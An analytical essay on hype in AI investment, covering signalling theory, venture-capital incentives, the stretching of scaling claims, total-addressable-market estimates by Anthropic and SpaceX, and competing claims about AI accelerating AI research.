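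If promises serve to raise money, they should grow with the need for it, and some evidence suggests they do. Audétat recounts a study by Ulrike Felt of how the press in four countries covered a breakthrough in superconductors in the late 1980s. Swiss, German and Austrian newspapers kept mostly to technical details. In the United States, where universities needed public support to get public money, newspapers printed far more about technological dreams and competition with Japan. With only four countries, differences in national journalism could explain the result just as well. In *Expectations and expertise in artificial intelligence*, Galanos used historical documents and interviews with 25 British specialists, and found similarly that both the definition of AI and the promises attached to it shifted over time with the funding on offer.

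### Acting as if the future were known

The economic sociologist Jens Beckert argues in *Imagined Futures* (Beckert, 2011) that because nobody can calculate the return on a truly new product, investors use an imagined future as a placeholder and act as if it were true. He calls these beliefs "fictional expectations" but doesn't mean that they are lies. A novelist makes untrue statements without deceiving anyone, because readers know the convention.

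The comparison is a weaker excuse for overstatement when the investor is inexperienced. A venture capitalist who hears hundreds of pitches knows how to discount a founder's forecast, but someone buying a few shares on a phone may not. For that buyer, the same forecast is a false statement if the company had no basis for it.

Some forecasts change the outcome they describe. Beckert (2016), in *Fictional expectations and the crisis of contemporary capitalism*, cites the promise Mario Draghi made in July 2012, as head of the European Central Bank, to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Greek and Portuguese borrowing costs fell at once, although nothing else about the two economies had changed. Pessimistic forecasts can do the same. In 1997, investors took a downturn in Thailand as a warning about the rest of Asia and pulled money out of countries such as Korea, which caused the trouble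 they had feared.

But belief is often not enough. Beckert also cites *Dow 36,000*, a 1999 book which predicted that the main American share index would more than triple within six years. In 2005 the index was still below 11,000. Draghi's bank could back up his words by buying bonds on a vast scale, whereas the book's writers could only hope that readers would buy shares. The index passed 36,000 in 2021, sixteen years late, but that does not strengthen the evidence they had in 1999.

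### Two start-ups and one investor

Economists explain overstatement in terms of what the buyer can check. Two hypothetical start-ups, Alder and Birch, both say their AI agent can settle insurance claims without human help. Only Alder's agent works. Alder is worth $100 million, Birch is worth nothing, and each wants to sell a 20% stake.

Suppose two startups, Alder and Birch, each offer a 20% stake. Alder's AI agent works, and the company is worth $100 million. Birch's agent doesn't work, and the company is worth nothing. An investor who knew this would pay $20 million for the stake in Alder and nothing for the one in Birch. An investor who knows only that one of the two agents works would value each company at the average, $50 million, and pay $10 million for either stake. Birch therefore gains $10 million by copying Alder's claims, and copying them costs nothing. Economists call such statements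 cheap talk. Since both companies would make the same claims, the investor can't use them to tell which agent works.

Alder loses, because it gets only half of what its stake is worth. If only one such start-up in ten has a working agent, the stake sells for even less, $2 million. Strong companies may then decide not to sell at all, which leaves investors with a still weaker selection. George Akerlof described this spiral in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars.

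Alder can solve this problem by doing something Birch can't afford to copy, a solution Michael Spence worked out in 1973. Suppose Alder lets an insurer try the agent on real claims for six months and pays for every mistake, which costs Alder $1 million. Birch could pass the trial only by secretly hiring people to do the work. The table shows what each company keeps from its share sale after paying for any trial.

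| What investors can go on | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of both companies | $20 million | $0 |
| Claims only | $10 million | $10 million |
| A trial that costs $25 million to fake | $19 million | $0 |
| A trial that costs $5 million to fake | $9 million | $5 million |

The trial is useful only if faking it costs more than the reward for passing. If faking it costs $25 million, Birch would spend more than the $20 million it could raise, so it doesn't fake it and investors can trust the result. If faking it costs $5 million, Birch fakes it, both companies pass, and investors go back to paying $10 million for either.

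A test that separates the two companies at low valuations stops working at the high valuations of a boom, unless cheating also gets harder. If investors decide that a working agent makes a company worth $1 billion, the stake sells for $200 million, and Birch will spend $25 million on a fake to get it. AI benchmarks have this weakness because a company can train specifically for a well-known test for much less than it would raise in a funding round.

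Strong companies have a reason to exaggerate too. Suppose investors have learned to halve every revenue forecast. If a company expects $100 million and says so, they will assume $50 million, so it has to forecast $200 million for them to arrive at the right figure. Investors are not fooled on average, but they underestimate any company whose founder forecasts accurately.

The example leaves out some incentives to be honest. A founder who needs the same investor again next year has a reputation to protect, and some false statements lead to lawsuits. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that even cheap talk can convey some information when the two sides' interests partly overlap.

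The theory predicts more exaggeration in forecasts than in claims about current products, because customers can test what an AI agent does now but not what its maker will earn in 2030.

Spending can partly substitute for proof. A company that signs contracts it can't cancel, as Anthropic has done for most of its compute, will suffer if its forecast is wrong, so the contracts are better evidence than a speech that it believes the forecast. But sincere managers can be mistaken, and much of the money at risk belongs to their investors.

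### What investors gain from a big story

Venture capital funds make most of their money from a few companies. A fund might put $10 million into each of ten start-ups. If six fail, three return the $10 million and one returns $270 million, the fund triples its money. Had the winner failed too, the fund would have lost 70%. The fund can lose at most $10 million by backing a failure, but it would have missed $260 million in profit by turning down the winner.

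Venture funds can have reason to prefer a long shot to a safer business. Suppose one founder offers a 50% chance that the fund's stake will be worth $30 million, and another offers a 5% chance of $500 million. The first stake is worth $15 million on average and the second $25 million, so the fund should prefer the second, even though it has a 95% chance of failing. That choice isn't dishonest, but it gives the first founder a strong reason to present a solid business as a long shot at an enormous market, and the fund has little reason to object. Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* quotes an interview in which Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said the venture capital model "needs to be understood as requiring hype."

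Early investors also gain when later ones become more enthusiastic. If a fund buys shares at a valuation of $50 million and the next round closes at $500 million, its stake is worth nearly ten times as much on paper, allowing for dilution by new shares. The fund's managers can use that gain to attract money for their next fund, and may be able to sell some shares long before anyone knows whether the product works. Even an investor who doubts the company's story can profit if the next buyer believes it. Beckert argues more generally that people whose returns depend on others' expectations have an interest in shaping those expectations.

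Competition between funds then discourages them from checking a company's claims. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, says that hype creates an illusion of a rapidly closing window and a fear of missing out. This fear can be rational. Suppose a fund can pay $8 million for a stake in a company that is equally likely to be Alder or Birch. The stake is worth $20 million if the company is Alder and nothing if it is Birch, so buying blind brings an expected profit of $2 million. With a thorough check, the fund would buy only if the company was Alder. It would then gain $12 million half the time, for an expected profit of $6 million. But if the chance of a rival taking the deal during the check is more than two in three, the expected profit from checking falls below $2 million and the fund does better to skip the check. When every fund reasons this way,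 a company can raise a lot of money without any of them checking it thoroughly.

Fieldwork suggests that founders adjust their stories to suit investors. In *Critical Hype Studies* (Galanos and Belsunces, 2025), a collection of conference abstracts, Michelle Venetucci of Yale describes research in Silicon Valley between 2022 and 2024. Two very young start-ups, in crypto and AI, frequently changed what they claimed to be building as investors' interests shifted. Venetucci concludes that such claims are weakly held beliefs, and that the pressure to find capital explains them better than any ideology about the future. In separate fieldwork published by CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study technology, entrepreneurs described hype as something that "had to be done".

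A third start-up in Venetucci's research was raising a Series A, usually the first large round after seed funding, and its investors based their decision on a revenue chart. This roughly fits the signalling theory, which predicts that investors rely on stories until they have sales figures to check. Three companies are too few to show how common the pattern is. A revenue chart is also of little use for judging a company whose valuation depends on a model that doesn't exist yet.

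### People who work on hype for a living

Founders and investors have professional help with hype. Pollock and Williams, two Edinburgh researchers, argue in their book *After Hype* that hype has become organised work. Its chapter *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* starts with the "hype cycle", a curve that Jackie Fenn of the research firm Gartner drew in 1995. It shows excitement about a technology peaking, collapsing and partly recovering. Fenn meant it mainly to warn buyers, but companies later began using it to time their purchases, for example by adopting a technology just after the collapse.

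Gartner and its competitors now rank suppliers, define product categories and hold briefings where suppliers present their plans. Suppliers hire specialists to coach them for these briefings. Pollock and Williams think this restrains hype to some extent, because suppliers have to justify their projections to analysts who have heard many others. They also report that suppliers shape their claims to suit the rankings and try to influence the criteria. Their evidence comes from business software, and the same restraint probably does not extend to the largest AI companies, which can address the public without an analyst's approval.

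Audétat criticizes Gartner's curve as part of the market in promises that it is supposed to measure. The curve also has a basic problem as a forecast, because some technologies never recover from the collapse in expectations and others never go through one.

People in the AI industry mostly recognise hype, but they tend to attribute it to others. *Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* draws on interviews with 37 founders, engineers and investors in New York, who distanced themselves from the "hype-beasts" of San Francisco while profiting from the same promises about AI. Oksana Dorofeeva, another contributor to Galanos and Belsunces's panel, interviewed 43 people who train machine-learning models. Most did not consider hype itself a problem, but objected to people who "overhype". This suggests that they judge claims against their own idea of AI's true value, which may be wrong.

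### The case for exaggeration

Defenders of hype can point to Moore's law, which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie called a self-fulfilling prophecy because companies that believed in it spent what was needed to keep up. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. Chip companies and their suppliers came to plan around the forecast, and from the 1990s they published joint roadmaps of what each part of the industry had to deliver and when.

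A forecast might even need to go beyond the evidence to get a project built. Suppose three suppliers must each spend $100 million on parts of a new chip-making process, and each gets back $150 million only if all three succeed in building their part. A supplier should invest only if it thinks the others have more than a two-in-three chance of succeeding. If the evidence supports only a 50% chance, all three stay out and the process is never built. If a respected figure announces that the chance is 90%, and the suppliers believe it, all three invest and the announcement comes true. The announcement is hype because the evidence didn't support it, but each supplier makes a $50 million profit.

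Overstating a trend can help make it come true only when the uncertainty is about what other people will do. Confidence could not stop a patient's immune system from rejecting a pig's organ. AI involves both social and technical uncertainty. Having enough power stations and chip factories depends partly on whether their builders expect demand. But whether more reinforcement learning will make an agent reliable is a technical question, and belief can help only by attracting money for experiments.

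Moore's law is also an odd example to use in defence of hype, because Moore extended a measured trend for a stated period and revised the rate when the data changed. Suppliers coordinated on that trend, so the case shows that shared expectations are useful, but not that they have to be inflated.

A second defence is that bubbles fund infrastructure that outlasts them. British investors lost heavily after the railway mania of the 1840s, but the country kept the track. Telecommunications companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s and many went bankrupt, but the surplus gave later internet companies cheap capacity. The economist Carlota Perez argued in 2002 that financial manias are a normal part of how societies install a new technology. If so, investors who knew the true odds would have built too little, and society benefits when investors overestimate their returns.

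How well this defence applies to AI depends on what the money buys. Buildings and grid connections can last for decades, but AI chips may be out of date within a few years, so a crash followed by a long slump would leave less behind than the railway bubble did. Trained models and research findings might survive better. To show that a bubble was worthwhile, its defenders would also need to compare what it built with what the same money would have built under more sober planning, which they seldom do.

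### Who bears the cost

Critics reply that the people who gain from hype often don't bear the losses when it fails. Brown describes deCODE, a company set up to study the genes of Iceland's population. The government encouraged Icelanders to see it as a national opportunity, and many invested large sums in its shares before they were listed. After the listing, the shares fell to less than a tenth of their original value. Many of the same people had also given the company their genetic data.

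Overstatement also does harm that doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. In discussion groups that Brown ran with Mike Michael, people with Parkinson's disease described reading about one breakthrough after another and then hearing no more about them. A member of the British body overseeing animal-to-human transplants said that supporters of the research had grossly overestimated its benefits and played down the harm to the monkeys involved. Brown also argues that high expectations cause research funding to swing between plenty and shortage, when smaller and steadier funding might have served researchers better. For AI, the equivalent worry would be that money and talent concentrate on one approach, and that good work on others stops for lack of both.

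A collapse in enthusiasm is poor evidence that the underlying idea was wrong. When Brown wrote in 2003, gene therapy and animal organ transplants both looked like failed promises. Regulators have since approved several gene therapies, including one for sickle-cell disease in 2023, and surgeons began transplanting organs from gene-edited pigs into living patients in 2022. deCODE went bankrupt in 2009, but its research continued under new owners. These later developments did not repay deCODE's Icelandic investors or make the early timetables honest.

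Belsunces Gonçalves makes the more political objection that AGI is "deep hype", a promise too vague and distant to test now, which its promoters use to attract money and to present regulation as obsolete. The point about vagueness is a good one. A company that promises general intelligence can always say that it needs more time, which is harder for a company that has promised a drug for one disease and visibly failed. But the paper goes too far in treating AGI as essentially a fiction. Researchers already measure parts of the promise, such as the length of software task a model can finish, and progress on those parts has been fast.

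### Sceptics have audiences too

The same reasoning applies to people who say that AI is overrated. A short seller, who profits when a share falls, has a direct interest in bad news. Authors, newsletter writers and academics can build a following by debunking AI, and may find it hard to change their minds in public. Rivals, such as the founders of start-ups that bet against ever-larger models, also gain. Researchers who want to make hype a field of study have some interest in hype being important.

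Frightening stories can also advertise a technology. Audétat points out that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's optimistic 1923 predictions about genetics owe much of their fame to *Brave New World*, the novel in which Aldous Huxley mocked them. People who warn that AI will take everyone's job accept its sellers' claims about what it can do and dispute only whether to welcome it.

Sceptics can also be careless about evidence. *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, put AI in a single speculative bubble with smartphones, blockchain and driverless vehicles. It argued that venture money and a rising stock market had amplified the story beyond the evidence on productivity. That criticism may have been fair for the group, but investors can't use it to judge which of the technologies will work. Most sceptics have far less money at stake than a company raising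 funds. In either case, a motive is a reason to check a claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

### The size of the exaggeration

None of these theories can be used to estimate how large the exaggeration is in a given case. Alder and Birch had the same incentive and used the same words, yet Alder's claim was true and Birch's was entirely false. Someone with an incentive to overstate may make a forecast that is 5% too high, ten times too high, or even too low, if the technology improves faster than the people selling it expected.

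Many scholars hold that hype can be distinguished from sound expectations only after the results are in. Pollock and Williams think experienced analysts can tell more plausible promises from less plausible ones in advance, though they concede that researchers still have to show how far buyers can rely on such judgments. Judging forecasts by their results also credits lucky guesses and faults careful forecasts that were upset by unforeseeable events. Measuring overstatement requires assessing each claim separately.

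## From a training curve to a market size: company claims traced step by step

The usual case for investing in an AI company makes five claims in sequence. It holds that more compute lowers a model's loss, that a lower loss brings higher test scores, that higher scores mean the model can do useful work, that customers will pay for that work, and that most of the money will go to the company raising funds. Researchers measure loss closely, and accountants do the same for past revenue, but the links between the two are largely assumed, as is any revenue after the latest accounts.

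### From loss to "intelligence"

In an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the company's early scaling results, "We had discovered a new square in the periodic table." Summify's *How To Build The Future* (2024) dates the interview to 8 November 2024. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, quoted the remark within days. In *An AI rumor you won't want to miss*, he objected that scaling laws are not laws of physics, only generalisations that held for a while, when there was enough fresh data and compute.

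Marcus is right that a scaling law is an unexplained pattern, but so was the periodic table for about half a century. Chemists trusted the table because Mendeleev used it to predict elements before anyone had found them. Scaling laws have passed similar tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasting GPT-4's loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Unlike an element's place in the table, though, the numbers in a scaling law change with the training data and the design of the model, and nobody knows how far the trend extends.

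Marcus also suspected that adding data and compute had reached diminishing returns. OpenAI's loss figures, published two years later, largely support this for its pretraining. But he also said that if a rumour of similar trouble at another company proved true, the industry could face the equivalent of a bank run. That did not happen, partly because reinforcement learning kept raising test scores while loss stayed flat.

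OpenAI was also fairly careful in its 2023 report when it moved from loss to test scores. It predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, left out the 15 hardest, and said that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

Altman dropped those limits in *Three Observations*, an essay he published in February 2025. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", and that it appears one can "spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". A logarithm is a reasonable approximation for prediction error over a modest range of compute. But researchers fitted scaling laws to prediction error over a stated range of compute, and Altman replaced the error with "intelligence" and the range with "arbitrary amounts".

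### From test scores to a remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the next step in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. Accepting this, he wrote, "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

The essay starts from two trends that researchers can estimate. OpenAI used far more compute for GPT-4 in 2023 than for GPT-2 in 2019, and better methods got more out of each unit of compute. Aschenbrenner multiplied these two gains to get the growth in "effective compute", which he estimated at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. He expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027.

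He then switched from effective compute to school levels. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and reasoned that another jump of the same size should produce something like an AI researcher, or a "drop-in remote worker" that an employer could hire like a person. Unlike effective compute, a school level is an impression rather than a quantity, and it is misleading for a system that could pass a bar exam but often miscounted the letters in a word.

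The straight line also doesn't show how uncertain the forecast was. The forecast ranged from three factors of ten, a thousandfold increase, to six, a millionfold increase. At the low end, the new jump would be much smaller than the old one, and by Aschenbrenner's own reasoning AGI would come later than 2027.

He was right to expect large gains from removing what he called hobbles, for example by letting a model think for longer before it answers. OpenAI released o1, which does this, three months after the essay came out. Models now finish day-long software tasks, but the drop-in worker remains unproven, since none of the models Epoch tried on its own staff's work met the standard it sets for employees.

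Around the time he published the essay, Aschenbrenner was starting an investment firm focused on AGI. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund, also called Situational Awareness, managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in the first half of that year. The fund makes the essay a promotional forecast, because Aschenbrenner makes money if people believe it. It also suggests that he believed the forecast himself, since he was investing based on it.

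However, the fund's returns are weak evidence for the forecast. Much of its money went into businesses that supply AI companies, such as data-centre operators and power producers. Their shares rise when AI companies spend heavily, whether or not the spending produces an AI remote worker.

### From useful work to revenue

The third observation in Altman's 2025 essay matters most to an investor. He wrote that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential", and that he therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He offered no measurement of that value.

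The claim matters because, according to his first observation, each equal step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last. If $1 billion of spending creates $3 billion of value, whether the next steps are profitable depends on how much each one multiplies that value.

| Spending | Value if each step multiplies it by 5 | By 10 | By 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
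| $10 billion | $15 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion |
| $100 billion | $75 billion | $300 billion | $1,200 billion |

Value grows exponentially in all three columns, but with a multiplier of 5, the $100 billion project loses $25 billion. "Super-exponential" means that the multiplier itself keeps rising, so it must eventually pass 10, after which more spending always pays off. Calling the growth super-exponential therefore assumes what an investor needs to find out. Even if the description is accurate, value to society isn't the same as revenue, because much of the value of a cheap and useful technology goes to its users.

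Aschenbrenner estimated revenue more simply. He noted that Microsoft Office had about 350 million paying subscribers, and said that if a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, sales would exceed $100 billion a year (the exact product is $140 billion). The subscriber count was real, but the one-third share and the $100 price were guesses.

Anthropic's prospectus has much better evidence. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash, whereas they used $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025.

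The prospectus also links revenue to better models. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports from the filing that models released in the six months to the end of September earned more than 80% of third-quarter revenue, so customers evidently pay for improvement. This is probably the strongest public evidence for any link in the chain after loss itself, although companies often retire old models or steer customers to new ones, which would also raise the new models' share.

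Two details make Anthropic's revenue look slightly less solid. The company counts sales through cloud marketplaces in full and books the marketplaces' fees as a cost, so its revenue includes money it doesn't keep. It also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules.

Cape Fear Advisors, an investment newsletter, forecast Anthropic's revenue for the next year. Every growth rate it measured from the filing gave $193 billion or more, but carrying forward the third quarter's slowdown gave about $82 billion. Because Anthropic had only six or seven quarters of rapid growth, a fundraiser and a sceptic could each choose an honest calculation and reach forecasts more than $100 billion apart.

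### Why one company should keep the money

A large market for AI does not guarantee that any particular AI company will profit from it. Anthropic addressed this in a 2023 pitch to investors, reported in TechCrunch's *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* (2023). The company wanted to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model "10 times more capable than today's most powerful AI". It said that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best ones in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

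The only clear number in the pitch was an estimate that the model would take around 10^25 calculations to train. "10 times more capable" has no agreed unit, and the claim about being too far ahead was a theory of competition with no supporting data.

The later record mostly counts against that theory so far. Anthropic and OpenAI had roughly equal scores on Epoch's index in November 2026. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter largely to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals', and lists several Claude releases that users disliked. If most revenue comes from models less than six months old, a company has to win its customers again about twice a year. The pitch could still prove right about later cycles, because it gave no date by which the leaders would pull away.

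Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by its partners Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users. Anthropic seems to be relying less on a few big buyers. Customers outside the top five generated 79% of its third-quarter revenue, compared with about 75% for the first nine months as a whole, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

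### Ways to enlarge a claim

None of the people above had to invent a result. They enlarged real ones, and the same few operations turn up again and again.

The simplest way to overstate a measured trend is to leave out the range over which it holds. Altman does this with the phrase "arbitrary amounts of money," which sets no upper limit. Sceptics do it too when they conclude from a stall in one company's pretraining that progress in AI has ended.

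Changing the unit is harder to notice. Loss is restated as intelligence, and effective compute as school years. Revenue is restated as run-rate revenue, which Anthropic defines as 28 days of usage multiplied by 13, plus monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12. This is a common way to describe a fast-growing business, but it counts money the company has not yet received. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while its third quarter multiplied by four gives $68 billion. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman called compute "the currency of the future", which makes it sound like savings, although for an AI company compute is mainly an expense.

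A speaker can also make a conditional forecast sound like a fixed date. Aschenbrenner's 2027 forecast depended on effective compute growing near the top of a very wide range, but people remember the year more easily than the range. In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days", and added that it might take longer. A few thousand days could mean anything from five and a half years (2,000 days) to almost twenty-five (9,000 days), so the phrase commits him to very little, even though it sounds specific.

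Claims about prices often use the best case. Altman's second observation was that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. As evidence, he wrote that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But OpenAI's list price for input text fell only sixfold between those launches, from $30 to $5 per million tokens. The 150-fold figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model whose prices were 200 times lower than GPT-4's for input and 100 times lower for output. Altman's example doesn't show that prices fall tenfold a year, though that may still be a fair summary of the wider market.

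Finally, a claim can be true in one sense of a word while readers understand it in another. AI companies use "reasoning" for models that write out intermediate steps before answering. Most people take the word to mean drawing sound conclusions, which these models often do, but not always. A critic who says that these models "don't really reason" may be using the second meaning to dismiss results that were reported using the first.

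The term "AGI" is worse because its definitions differ so much. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In December 2024, The Information reported that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. Sequoia's essay defines it as "the ability to figure things out". An ordinary coding agent arguably meets Sequoia's definition today but is far from meeting the one in OpenAI's charter, so an investor who reads that AGI has arrived needs to ask which definition the writer meant.

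In 2024, the square in the periodic table stood for the scaling results. In a later conversation with Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, Altman used the image for reasoning models, calling them a square "that no one has built with yet", according to the transcript published by Singju Post. The image now described an opening for start-ups rather than a measured curve.

### The $30 trillion market

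The total addressable market, or TAM, combines all of these links. It is the yearly revenue a company would have if it captured the whole market it defines as its own. In August 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic would probably tell investors its TAM was more than $30 trillion. *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) compares this to a quarter of the world's economic output. Dina makes a more telling comparison with the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares. Their combined revenue in the previous year was $2.4 trillion, less than a twelfth of Anthropic's figure.

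The figure is so large because Anthropic reportedly started from all the work that AI models could complete, whereas a software company would normally start from what customers spend on software. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the venture capital firm Backed VC, defended the logic to Nolan. Older software helped an accountant work faster, but Claude can write a whole program, so its market is arguably what employers pay people to write programs. The same reasoning extends to law, accounting, engineering and outsourced office work.

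Other companies had made similar claims before going public. Uber's 2019 prospectus put its market at $5.7 trillion. The figure covered practically every journey in 175 countries, including those by private car and public transport. In the same year, the office-rental company WeWork claimed a market of $1.6 trillion, according to Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026), or $3 trillion, according to Dina. It later abandoned its offering.

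In May 2026 SpaceX claimed a much larger market of $28.5 trillion, which it called "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history" (Fortune, 2026). Space itself made up $370 billion, and satellite internet and phone services $1.6 trillion. The other $26.5 trillion was AI, including $22.7 trillion for business applications. The Star (2026) had already reported the AI share in April and contrasted it with SpaceX's existing business, which earned $11.4 billion from connectivity and $4.1 billion from space in 2025.

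*SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, by Cape Fear Advisors, examines each part of the total and finds the space figure defensible. SpaceX appears to have reached $870 billion for home internet by counting every household outside China and Russia, about 1.75 billion, at roughly $42 a month. That sum is about twice what industry researchers expect all broadband companies to earn in 2030. The $22.7 trillion came from an estimate of the whole digital economy rather than spending on business software. SpaceX also gave no year for its total, which mixes current figures with projections for 2030.

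Ryan Cummings, an economist at Stanford, told Axios that the number was "farcical". In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, Aswath Damodaran (2026), a finance professor at New York University known for valuing companies, calls the TAM "a gaming tool in the hands of founders, venture capitalists and bankers" and dismisses a $22 trillion market for AI as fiction. He thinks any discussion of AI as a business has to start with the size of its market, but he objects to how people estimate it.

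The newsletter writer Fred Hickey attacked Anthropic's figure by pointing out that the whole American economy produces $32.5 trillion a year. The comparison is catchy but unfair, because Anthropic sells to much of the world. Hickey also has an incentive to please his readers, who expect the market to crash.

A large claim is a less reliable sign of a bad investment than critics suggest. The table shows each company's claimed market divided by its yearly revenue around the time it filed. For Amazon and Anthropic, yearly revenue is the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

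| Company | Claimed market | Multiple of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 1997 | $90 billion (books) | about 1,400 |
| Uber, 2019 | $5.7 trillion (journeys) | about 500 |
| SpaceX, 2026 | $28.5 trillion (mostly AI) | about 1,500 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | more than $40 trillion (wages) | about 590 |

Amazon's claim was almost as large as SpaceX's relative to the business each company had at the time, though it sounds modest and Axios cites it as the opposite of SpaceX's. It was also far too low, since Amazon now sells many times more than the world then spent on books. Uber became a large and profitable company while capturing very little of the market it claimed. Its 2024 revenue, including food delivery, was about $44 billion, less than 1% of the figure it had given for journeys alone. Amazon's claim differs from the others mainly in that readers were already paying booksellers $90 billion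 a year, while nobody yet pays an AI company $40 trillion for office work.

The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October gives a larger figure than the reported $30 trillion and labels it more carefully. Cape Fear Advisors quotes the filing as saying that the work of knowledge workers "represented more than $40 trillion in economic value globally in 2025". A note on method defines this value as their wages. Anthropic then writes of its potential to make those workers "meaningfully more productive", which is a much weaker claim than saying it could collect their wages as revenue.

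The prospectus makes a more restrained claim than the August report, though its number is no smaller. Economists can estimate total wages, but a prospectus usually narrows its market in stages, from the largest imaginable total to what the company can serve and then to what it can realistically win. Uber did some of this, but Anthropic gave only one gross figure.

An investor has to supply the missing stages. Revenue equals total wages, times the share of the work that AI can do, times the share of that work employers hand over, times the price of AI as a fraction of the wage, times the company's share of sales. If those four fractions are 30%, 50%, 20% and 25%, $40 trillion in wages becomes $300 billion a year in revenue. If competition cuts the price to 10% of the wage and the company's share to 15%, revenue falls to $90 billion, about a third more than Anthropic was already earning at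 its third-quarter rate. These fractions are invented, but in any realistic version nearly all the uncertainty is in the four numbers that the prospectus leaves out.

Price is the most awkward of them. Measuring a market in wages assumes that customers will pay about as much for AI work as for human work. Yet Altman's second observation was that the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year, which would mean a thousandfold drop in three years. Customers would buy far more at the lower price, and companies would sell better models for harder work. But if competition is driving prices down that fast, employers would keep most of the $40 trillion as savings. Brunicki, who defends the logic of the number, told Nolan that cheaper systems built on open-source models could easily reduce Anthropic's share.

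He also expects professional investors to treat the TAM as a kind of mission statement, build their own forecasts from contracts and planned products, and look more closely at Anthropic's reported ambition of nearly $200 billion in yearly sales by the end of the decade. That is 0.5% of $40 trillion. Damodaran estimates that sales of about $1.2 trillion within ten years, or 3% of $40 trillion, would justify a $2 trillion price. Brunicki thinks retail investors are more likely to take the TAM at face value.

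### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic's prospectus also depends on the claim that its product will help invent its own successor, a claim rarely made in earlier sales pitches for software. Mowshowitz interprets "closing the loop", meaning using AI to improve AI, as the company's core business plan, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If the loop works, growth could exceed any past trend. Investors therefore want to know whether it has started, but the companies' own statements conflict.

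In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

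*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November 2026) reports on an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The two statements can both be true. If the remaining research problems get 30% harder each year and AI makes researchers 30% more productive, progress stays steady and AI is still a major reason for it. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. But an investor who heard only the interview would probably picture acceleration, which the company had just said it could not find. The October report deserves more weight because it gave figures that a later report can contradict, whereas "a major factor" could describe almost any contribution.

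Anthropic made the opposite error, understating how much its AI progress had sped up. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

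A lower estimate is convenient for Anthropic in a risk report, because its safety policy imposes extra obligations if AI-accelerated progress crosses a threshold. The report also has different readers from a fundraising pitch, where a company might be expected to exaggerate such a finding. The understatement may also have been innocent, since METR was working with later data and the pace of research is hard to measure. Either way, anyone who assumed that Anthropic always inflates its progress would have corrected the August report in the wrong direction. That same month, newspapers were reporting Anthropic's plan to claim a $30 trillion market.

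On 10 November Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. The policy applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. Anthropic based its statement on "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had seen from current ones, although METR had just reported that a good deal of speed-up was already visible.

Outsiders cannot settle the difference, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up too. That is plausible, and if true, it is a risk of publishing that few other industries face. But the redactions also force the public to rely on METR for both the most valuable claim in Anthropic's business plan and the finding that Anthropic had understated it.

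## Studies of press releases, product launches and news coverage

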